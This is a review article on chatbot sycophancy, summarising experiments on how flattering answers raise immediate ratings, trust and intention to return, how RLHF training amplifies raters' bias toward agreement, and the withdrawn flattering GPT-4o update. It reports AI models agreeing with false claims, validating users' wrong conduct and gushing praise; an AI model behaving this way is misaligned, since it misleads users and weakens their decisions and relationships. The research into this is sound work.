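# Short-term ratings and long-term trust when chatbots flatter users

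## What is being measured: flattery, ratings and trust

In chatbot research, sycophancy (in everyday language, flattery) is a tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. People often like flattering answers, but it is harder to find out whether they keep liking them, because most ratings come in within minutes of the conversation, long before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

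Someone might tell a chatbot that they left a friend off a guest list. One chatbot replies that this was reasonable, while another asks how the friend probably felt and suggests an apology. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 800 people, each of whom discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-turn live chat. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. On average, people rated the endorsing chatbot higher, although it left them less willing to repair the relationship.

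### How ratings reach a chatbot

Ratings like these matter outside the laboratory because companies use them to build chatbots. In the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use many such choices to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people will like and gives each answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

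*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on ratings affects a small bias among raters. In the standard model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). The function 1/(1 + e^−t) converts this difference, t, into a probability. Training then multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

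Suppose a user states something false and the chatbot can only agree or correct them. Raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which puts its score about 0.41 above the other. If the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time, training with β = 1 makes it agree in 60% of cases, matching the raters' preference. Training with β = 5 amplifies that preference, and the chatbot agrees in about 88% of cases. If raters instead picked the correction 60% of the time, the same training would make the chatbot correct the user in about 88% of cases.

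In the best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer raters preferred, though truthfulness also predicted their preference. The preference model used to train the chatbot Claude 2 scored a flattering answer above a helpful correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions tested. Human raters mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

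More recent work suggests that the preference for agreeable answers is smaller and less consistent. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website vote. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. Much of the gap also came from cases where the user was right, in which agreement is not sycophancy.

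The results are less reassuring for moral and interpersonal claims. When the researchers' grading program judged such claims invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Raters' preferences therefore depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

Companies also use ratings to choose between finished versions of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a candidate version to a small number of users and compares their voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025 an update to its GPT-4o model did well in such a test. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. The technology news site The Decoder reported that this version won because users came back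 more often. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback. That explanation assumes that feedback over a longer period would have been different.

### Agreement, validation and praise

"Flattery" covers several behaviours, and people do not react to them all alike.

Agreement with a factual claim is the easiest to study because a researcher can check the claim. For example, a chatbot is wrong if it agrees with a user who writes that Nice is the capital of France.

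Validation means affirming the user's feelings, actions or self-image, and it can occur without agreement. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but still takes the user's side. Researchers can't look up whether such a reply was warranted, so they use a proxy for the truth, such as the majority verdict of an online forum on who was at fault.

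Praise is a favourable verdict on the user or the user's work. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that "I understand why you feel that way" validates an emotion without praising anyone, while "That is a brilliant insight" is praise. A chatbot can disagree with a user and praise them in the same answer. It can also confirm a wrong sum and add a compliment, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates. Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it. Congratulations for adding five and five would suit a small child but would be odd for a mathematics professor. Using a measure that accounts for this, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on moral reasoning, where users are least able to check whether they earned it, and in 0.3% of its answers on chemistry.

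People draw their own distinctions, which do not quite match these. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and describe the chatbot's behaviour. The answers fell into three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. Excitement was associated with a good opinion of the chatbot and obsequiousness with a bad one, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. The participants were reading someone else's conversations, and people may well be more forgiving of flattery aimed at themselves. Still, two studies of "sycophancy" could get opposite results if the chatbot gushes in one and quietly takes the user's side in the other.

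### What researchers record

Approval also comes in several forms.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Quality rating | How good the user thinks the answer was, often on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Satisfaction | How pleased the user is with the conversation as a whole |
| Performance trust | Belief that the chatbot is competent and reliable |
| Moral trust | Belief that the chatbot is honest and well-meaning |
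| Return intention | How willing the user says they are to use the same chatbot again for a similar matter |
| Choice | Which chatbot the user picks after trying more than one |
| Continued use | Whether the user in fact comes back |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the quarrel experiment, lists the items used to measure the two kinds of trust. For performance trust, participants rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the chatbot was. For moral trust, they rated it on qualities including truthfulness, genuineness and integrity.

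Most of the measures in the table can be taken at different times. An immediate rating is the user's judgement of quality or satisfaction at the end of an answer or conversation, before its consequences are known. A hindsight rating is the user's judgement of the same conversation after learning how the advice turned out. Developers can train on either kind, but nearly all the ratings used to train preference models are immediate.

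The measures can differ because they capture different things. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. A majority wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. Someone can therefore choose a flattering chatbot while knowing that better advice is available elsewhere, and learning that its advice was poor might not change that choice much.

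Enjoyment and continued use can also diverge. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, borrow a distinction from psychology between "liking" an experience and "wanting" to repeat it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep seeking out what they enjoy less and less. In that case, falling ratings would not show that users are about to leave. Users who say they intend to return may not do so, because returning also depends on habit, price and which app is already on their phone. Multi-week experiments are of limited help in studying continued use, since participants come back for the next session because they signed up for it.

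### Reading the experiments

Almost all the stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to chatbots. Without random assignment, a comparison would mix up the effect of flattery with differences between people who seek it out and people who avoid it. With enough participants, random assignment spreads those differences evenly across the groups. Long studies lose some of this protection if people who dislike their chatbot drop out, so the completion rate matters. It was 89% in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

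The measured effect of flattery depends heavily on the comparison condition, the chatbot that researchers test the flattering one against. It may be the unmodified default, a neutral chatbot or a challenging one. Cheng and colleagues instructed theirs to treat the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable. They left out a neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as tacit approval. The choice is defensible, but their gap in ratings combines the pleasure of being endorsed with the displeasure of being criticized, and the experiment did not measure how much each contributes. Ibrahim and colleagues used both neutral and challenging chatbots, which makes their results easier to interpret.

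Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data. With seven or more measures of approval available, at least one will probably favour flattery by chance, and preregistration stops researchers from deciding afterwards that this was the measure they cared about.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. The average was 5.51 out of 7 among users of the flattering chatbot and 5.70 among users of the neutral one. The standard deviation was roughly 0.95 points, so the difference of 0.19 gives d = 0.20. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is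 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.2 means that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. At d = 0.5, the figure is about 64%. Effects of this size can matter a great deal across a billion users even when they are impossible to see in any one user.

### Three tests of whether approval lasts

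The simplest test is to ask people again later. Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people talk to a chatbot once and questioned them again a month later.

The same project also tested repetition by having a separate group of 2,028 people hold short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of time passing from the effect of repeated conversations.

In the most demanding test, users learn that the advice was bad, and researchers then collect hindsight ratings or check whether trust drops. Users may not learn this on their own, even over time or with repeated use. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a friend, they may lose the friend and never connect the two events.

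Correction is a fall in the flattering chatbot's advantage in ratings, trust or use as time passes or errors come to light. It can happen because users learn that something was wrong, or through habituation, in which an experience loses its appeal through repetition alone. Users who have learned that a chatbot flatters should trust its competence less and be warier of the next chatbot that does the same, while users who are only bored with compliments may enjoy them again from a new product.

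A study by Kirk and colleagues illustrates habituation. They altered a model's internal activations to make it seek a personal relationship with the user more or less strongly, a trait related to flattery but not identical to it. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness, which had barely differed between the versions, stayed flat all month. Roughly half of the narrowing in engagement came from rising ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions, so the change in the gap overstates how far ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell.

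## How much users prefer flattery after one conversation

After one conversation, people rate a chatbot about half a point higher on a seven-point scale if it takes their side than if it tells them they were wrong. The best evidence comes from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US adults, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The *Science* figures replace those in their October 2025 preprint, which covered only two of the experiments and 1,604 people.

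Half a point is a moderate difference. What it means depends on what the two chatbots actually wrote.

### How the researchers made the answers

In two of the experiments, participants read a short story and imagined being the narrator. The four stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with them. In one story, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, spends the rest of Christmas in tears. In another, a mother defends her 16-year-old daughter, who refused to cook dinner for the aunt they were staying with.

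Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o's original answers as the flattering versions. To create the critical versions, they had GPT-4o rewrite its answers to reach the forum's verdict, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping its usual style. According to the flattering version, the expectant father had handled things as cautiously as he could and should not feel guilty. According to the critical version, his "actions were poorly thought out", and such insensitivity was a likely reason his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family.

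The first of these experiments, with 804 people, also varied the tone. Half the participants read an answer in plain, machine-like wording, and half read one that sounded like a close friend. In the second, with 801 people, everyone read the plain wording, but the researchers told half that another person had written it.

The third experiment was the live chat with 800 people. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and turned away 881, mostly because they had never had a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Both chatbots were GPT-4o with hidden instructions. One had to treat the user's conduct as justified, and the other had to condemn it. Both had to be polite and empathic, and could suggest an apology or any other step only if the user asked about it.

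The flattering chatbot was fairly realistic. Given the same conversations, the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as it did and far more often than the critical chatbot did. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot similar to 2025 products with one that few people would have come across.

The live chats are harder to interpret than the stories in one respect. A forum majority had judged the stories' narrators to be wrong, so endorsing them was at least arguably unwarranted. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, in which a fair adviser could have taken either side. Some users therefore presumably got support they deserved from the flattering chatbot or unfair blame from the critical one, and their ratings partly reflect that.

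### Ratings, trust and the wish to return

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a flattering answer than after a critical one. The two kinds of trust are measured on a scale from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7. The figures for the first experiment come from answers in the plain tone.

| Outcome | Stories, tone varied (804 people) | Stories, source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
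|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Return intention | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences remained statistically significant after Cheng and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes at once.

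Quality ratings were 9 to 15% higher for flattering answers, performance trust was 6 to 8% higher, moral trust was 6 to 9% higher and intention to return was 13% higher. These percentages are easy to misread because they are relative increases in the average rating. In the live chat, the 9% rise in quality means the average went from roughly 5.3 to 5.8 out of 7. In the first story experiment, the gap was 0.42 points averaged across both tones, also about 9%.

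The 0.46-point difference in quality ratings in the live chat corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.33, using a standard deviation of about 1.4 points estimated from the confidence interval. If one person from each group were picked at random, the user of the flattering chatbot would have given the higher quality rating about 59% of the time. By the same calculation, d is about 0.31 for return intention and for performance trust, and slightly less for moral trust.

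People evidently don't need to be flattered to think a chatbot's answers are good or to consider using it again. The critical chatbot treated people's conduct as morally unacceptable throughout the conversation, and they still rated its answers about 5.3 out of 7. Their intention to return averaged about 4.8, compared with 5.4 for the flattering chatbot.

Ratings varied about as much with users' topics and attitudes to AI as with flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' regressions on the live chats, people who talked about having excluded someone rated the answers 0.38 points higher than people who talked about having meddled in someone else's business. Each extra point on a scale of positive attitudes to AI was associated with a 0.43-point higher intention to return. A company that compared two chatbots without randomly assigning users could easily mistake a difference in topics or users for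 an effect of flattery.

Performance trust and moral trust rose by nearly the same amount. This is a little odd, because eight rounds of conversation about a personal quarrel give a user hardly any evidence of whether a chatbot is dependable or meticulous, two components of performance trust. The ratings probably reflect general goodwill towards a chatbot that took the user's side. Such trust isn't based on the chatbot's record of good advice, so it's unclear how repeated bad advice would affect it.

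Flattery affected what people thought of themselves more than what they thought of the chatbot. In the live chat, it raised their conviction that they had been right by 1.03 points (a d of about 0.63), roughly twice the effect on quality ratings. It lowered their willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour by about half a point. After critical answers, 75% of participants' messages to the other person in the quarrel contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

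One reason may be that the flattering chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical one did. Its users therefore had little new information that might make them question their own conduct or the advice when they gave their ratings.

### Does a friendlier critic do as well?

A curt critical answer could lose to a flattering one because it is curt. The first story experiment offers a way to check, since it varied the tone and the verdict separately. The researchers fitted a model of the form

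rating = a + b·F + c·W + d·(F × W),

where F is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a critical one, and W is 1 for a warm tone and 0 for a plain one. The advantage of flattery is b when the tone is plain and b + d when it is warm. (This d is a coefficient and has nothing to do with Cohen's d.)

For moral trust, Cheng and colleagues estimated b at 0.61 and d at −0.57. Flattery raised moral trust by 0.61 points when both answers were plainly worded, but by only about 0.04 points when both were warm. People trusted the chatbot's integrity about as much after reading friendly criticism as after reading friendly flattery. The friendly criticism in the pregnancy story was very warm. The chatbot stressed the importance of being honest "as a friend would" and ended with reassurance and a heart emoji.

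The estimate is imprecise, because the confidence interval for d runs from −1.14 to roughly zero. In the preprint's figures, Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency for quality, where the advantage of flattery shrank from 0.64 points in the plain tone to 0.22 in the warm one, but that change could easily be due to chance. Tone can't explain all of flattery's advantage, because both chatbots in the live chat were instructed to be polite and empathic, and the flattering one still scored 0.45 points higher on moral trust. A kinder manner seems to recover part of what a chatbot loses by criticizing users.

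In the second story experiment, people who were told that a person had written the answer rated its quality 0.64 points higher than people who were told that an AI had written the same text, and their moral trust was 1.09 points higher. But the label did not reliably change how far flattery swayed people's view of the quarrel, so someone can be sceptical of AI advice and still be swayed by an AI that takes their side.

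The researchers also tested whether age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI or experience with it changed the effect of flattery on ratings, trust or intention to return, and found that none reliably did. In the live chat, flattery appeared to raise intention to return less among men and among more agreeable people, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An experiment of this size could miss real differences between groups, so the result mainly rules out the possibility that only a small, unusual minority likes being flattered.

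### Choosing between three chatbots

Each participant in these experiments saw only one version of the answer. In real life people can compare chatbots, and a flattering one might look worse next to a more thoughtful one. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in the choice experiment, where 500 people discussed a personal situation with each unlabelled chatbot for three turns before picking one.

Of the 500 participants, 273 (54.6%) chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected if people had picked at random. The other 227 split fairly evenly between the neutral and challenging chatbots. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true share preferring flattery could be anywhere from just over 50% to 59%. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the chatbots made a detectable difference.

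All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and formatting. The flattering chatbot was also instructed to agree with the user's views and support them. The neutral chatbot was harder to make because the model tends to flatter users even without instructions. The researchers had it write an ordinary answer, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. This editing may have made its answers read a little less naturally, which could have lost it some votes. For the challenging chatbot, the researchers added a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

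People who chose the flattering chatbot said they did so mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice. They gave these reasons after choosing, and people don't always know why they like something, but another of the team's experiments suggests the same explanation.

In that experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The flattering one scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54), on esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of one's strengths (d = 0.73), and on giving people confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39). The difference in informational support, which covers practical advice and new perspectives, was tiny and not statistically significant (d = 0.07).

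This seems to conflict with the higher quality ratings that Cheng and colleagues found. There are two likely explanations. They compared the flattering chatbot with a critical one rather than a neutral one. They also asked a broader question. Participants rated the "quality" of an answer without being told what that meant, and someone who has just felt understood may well count that feeling as part of quality. A developer who wants to know whether users found the advice useful can ask them directly, since a general rating mixes usefulness with comfort.

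Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important different kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from someone close to them. Those asked about an AI rated emotional support as considerably less important (d = 0.77), while both groups rated informational support about equally. A survey of what people want would therefore be a poor way to predict which chatbot they pick after trying several.

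### Political talk

People bring their own opinions to a political conversation and may take disagreement as a sign of bias. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments on this by Rathje and colleagues. In the first, participants discussed gun control with a flattering chatbot, a disagreeable one or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people and other political issues.

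Participants enjoyed the flattering chatbots more and tended to see them as unbiased. Ibrahim and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that participants' views also became more extreme. Whether users' approval lasts depends more on seeing the chatbot as unbiased than on enjoying it. A user who realises that a chatbot is just being nice can discount its praise, but a user who thinks its agreement is impartial has no reason to.

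Cheng and colleagues found signs of the same confusion in conversations about personal conflicts. Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Such remarks were uncommon. When participants wrote freely about the live chat, 7% of those with the flattering chatbot mentioned objectivity or a lack of bias, compared with 8% of those with the critical one. But we would expect a larger gap if people had generally noticed that the flattering chatbot took their side whatever they said. In the second story experiment, they also found that flattery did more to convince people they were right, and to reduce their willingness to make amends, when people saw the adviser as more objective.

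Some users do notice the difference. In the choice experiment, those who preferred the challenging chatbot considered its advice the most objective. But they had tried all three styles within a few minutes, and most people who use a chatbot at home see only one answer.

### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

In a 2026 paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart published an experiment that separates enjoyment from thought. According to Lee's Korean article on the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its default form.

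People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater mental effort.

So users can like a chatbot less and be less inclined to return to it, yet rate it higher on something they value. A product team would have picked the validating chatbot if it had asked only "Did you enjoy this?" and the challenging one if it had asked only "Did you learn anything?" As Lee points out, the experiment does not show that the challenged participants went on to make better decisions. Their longer replies are also ambiguous, since people write more both when they defend themselves and when they reconsider.

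The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and mental effort. This fits with the check by Cheng and colleagues, in which ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as the chatbot instructed to do so. An experiment that compares a flattering chatbot with an unmodified one may therefore be comparing two flattering chatbots, and a small difference in ratings would then be weak evidence of how people respond to candour. That may be one reason why some experiments have found no advantage for flattery.

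### What one session cannot show

In all of these experiments, including the live chats about past quarrels, people gave their ratings before they could act on the advice. How things turned out afterwards might change their opinion of the chatbot, but it wouldn't necessarily make them think less of a flattering one, since the other person might apologise first.

The participants also didn't know what kind of chatbot they had been given. Only after they had rated it did Cheng and colleagues tell them that its stance was part of the experiment and not a real judgement of their conduct. The ratings therefore don't show what the same people would have said later, once they knew the chatbot would have endorsed them whatever they had done.

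Participants only said they intended to return, which committed them to nothing. The title of the *Science* paper refers to "dependence", but the evidence for it is these stated intentions and the trust ratings. The choice experiment comes somewhat closer to measuring behaviour because people had to give up two chatbots to pick one. Still, they were paid participants, and they chose a chatbot for further conversation a few minutes after first using all three. Their preference could fade or grow stronger by the fifth conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues studied the effects of repeated use in a separate three-week study.

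## When flattery does not raise ratings

Flattering chatbots usually get better ratings than critical ones, but not better ratings than ordinary commercial chatbots. They can even get worse ratings if people notice the flattery. The comparison with ordinary chatbots matters in practice because a company that makes its chatbot more flattering is replacing a version that was probably quite agreeable already.

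### Adding flattery to the default

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas, or sets of behaviour. They instructed the objective persona to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The mild flatterer had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. The strong flatterer had to agree even with claims it could identify as wrong, and never say the user was wrong. The default persona got no such instructions.

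Naveed and Fain first tested how the personas behaved. In one test, the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to invite common misconceptions, and a simulated user then repeatedly pushed for a different answer. Other tests measured how often the model validated users, accepted their assumptions, or told each side in the same quarrel that they were not at fault.

Then 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion they rated from 1 to 5 how respectfully the chatbot had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were overall.

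| | Objective | Default | Mild flatterer | Strong flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Clears both sides of a quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Respect, relative to objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, relative to objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

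The personas' behaviour changes across the whole table, but ratings rise only between the objective persona and the default, where average trust goes from 3.73 to 4.26. Neither flattering persona differed significantly from the default on respect, satisfaction or trust.

The most likely reason is that the default already flatters. It took the user's side on 71.7% of two-option questions about language technology, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona, where 50% would be neutral. When a user said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the default gave warmer feedback than it otherwise would in about 95% of the comparisons that were not ties. Both flattering personas did so slightly less often. Satisfaction with the default also averaged 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. However, with only about 50 people per persona, Naveed and Fain could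 easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points.

The objective persona's poor ratings are harder to explain. It trailed the default on satisfaction by 16% of the scale's length. In the live chats by Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot trailed the flattering one on quality by only about 8%, even though it had to condemn people's conduct. Disagreement alone probably doesn't explain the larger gap. Naveed and Fain also told the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it had made its point, while they told both flatterers to be warm. Participants may have disliked its brevity or coolness as much as its independence. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of agreement and tone.

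All four personas scored 53 to 54% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test that puts no pressure on the model, so the instructions changed how easily the model gave in but left its knowledge much the same. The people who rated the personas were discussing matters of opinion and never had to choose between a correct answer and a pleasant one, so their ratings don't show that they would knowingly choose the pleasant one.

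Participants may have disliked becoming less confident in their opinions. This happened in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the default. They changed their opinions about equally often with every persona, in 36 to 39% of discussions.

In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised each after at least two rounds of feedback. People whose chatbot had the objective persona added about 15 words per email, while the others added 7 to 9. An automated grader found that the emails improved by about 0.3 points out of 5 on average, with no detectable difference in final quality between personas. Naveed and Fain report ratings of the chatbot only for the policy discussions. Ratings for the email task would have helped show whether people mind blunt feedback less when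 they have asked for help with a piece of work.

### A larger test with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared two levels of flattery among 1,510 US adults, who had about 10,000 conversations in all. Each participant made ten decisions from a pool of thirty, such as how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund, or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. For most decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing.

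The ordinary version imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more flattering version had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary version raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Each participant used both versions without knowing which was which, so Conlon and Schwardmann could compare the same person's ratings of the two.

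People rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on scales from 1 to 5. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again (the average was 65%), though this difference could more easily be due to chance. These effects are tiny. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised perceived usefulness by 0.18 points and the wish to use the chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points. But the sample was large enough that a substantial preference for extra flattery would have shown up.

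Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

Another possible reason is that the ordinary version was more useful. It reduced people's errors on questions with a correct answer, while the more flattering version seems to have helped less. People felt surer of their decisions after talking to the more flattering version but still rated it slightly less useful, which suggests that usefulness ratings can reflect something other than reassurance.

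Most of these decisions were about small sums, policies or puzzles. Few people's pride depends much on how they allocate savings, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may have stronger effects in matters closer to a person's identity or ego. Their results don't contradict the preference for flattery in conversations about personal conflicts, but they make it unsafe to assume that the preference extends to every kind of advice or keeps growing as companies add flattery.

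### When more support lowers trust

If users have a preferred level of support, an experiment with only two chatbots can easily miss it. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) used five levels instead. About 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a chatbot's answer. The five levels were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic", which meant glorifying the user.

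Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative answers and fell at the two most flattering levels. The fall was clearest in conflicts at work. Perceived warmth also generally peaked at the affirmative level, but in conflicts over personal relationships it rose again at the most extreme level. People who are hurt may welcome lavish support that would seem absurd in a work dispute.

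A researcher who tested only the critical and affirmative answers would conclude that taking the user's side raises trust, while one who tested only the affirmative and hyper-sycophantic answers would conclude that it lowers trust. This may explain part of the apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues. Their flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary products did, and was probably closer to the middle of such a range than to the hyper-sycophantic end.

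Perceived sycophancy rose most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic levels, where trust also began to fall. This fits the idea that flattery reduces trust once people recognise it. However, Yu and Rau had a model write the answers to specification, and participants read them instead of having a conversation. Someone reading a series of answers on a questionnaire can easily notice when one is excessively flattering.

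### Compliments and changing sides

A chatbot can flatter users by complimenting them or by shifting its opinions towards theirs. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and that either adapted to the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Every version opened with a balanced overview, so an attentive participant could see the adapting chatbot change its position.

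Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot was, for example whether it seemed to be pretending in order to please users. The averages on a seven-point scale were:

| Manner | Keeps presenting both sides | Adapts to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting was associated with 0.48 points less authenticity when the chatbot was complimentary and 0.38 points more when it was neutral. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

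(3.55 − 4.03) − (4.09 − 3.71) = −0.86.

The interaction is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the standard errors are too large for either gap to be convincing alone. So the result is decent evidence that compliments change how people see agreement, but weaker evidence that agreement looks fake in one case and sincere in the other.

Sun and Wang conclude that trust follows the same pattern, but their evidence is indirect. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of adapting on trust passes through authenticity. For cognitive trust, which is close to performance trust, this indirect effect was 0.16 points lower with a complimentary manner than with a neutral one (confidence interval −0.37 to −0.01). They report no direct interaction between manner and stance on trust. Participants also rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so a general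 dislike of the chatbot could have lowered both.

Flattery raised trust in other ways. People felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot adapted to them (2.09 against 2.75), and they felt more as if they were in contact with a person when it was complimentary (4.10 against 3.56). Both reactions were associated with higher trust. A chatbot that compliments users and adopts their opinions may therefore gain trust by being pleasant but lose some by seeming fake, and Sun and Wang's analysis doesn't show which effect is larger.

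Participants' comments help explain the difference in manner. Among those whose chatbot both complimented them and adapted to them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. A 26-year-old man whose chatbot adapted to him in a neutral manner also noticed that it agreed with him, but he decided this was because he had made good points. Reactions like his suggest that users may not see through flattery even when they notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them.

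### Recognised flattery and trust

Rehani and colleagues drew the eight items of the Social Sycophancy Scale from dictionary definitions and earlier research. Researchers can use the scale to check which kinds of flattery go with distrust. In two samples of about 290 people each, participants read a conversation in which a chatbot either flattered or challenged the user. They then rated the chatbot on the eight items and said how much they trusted it.

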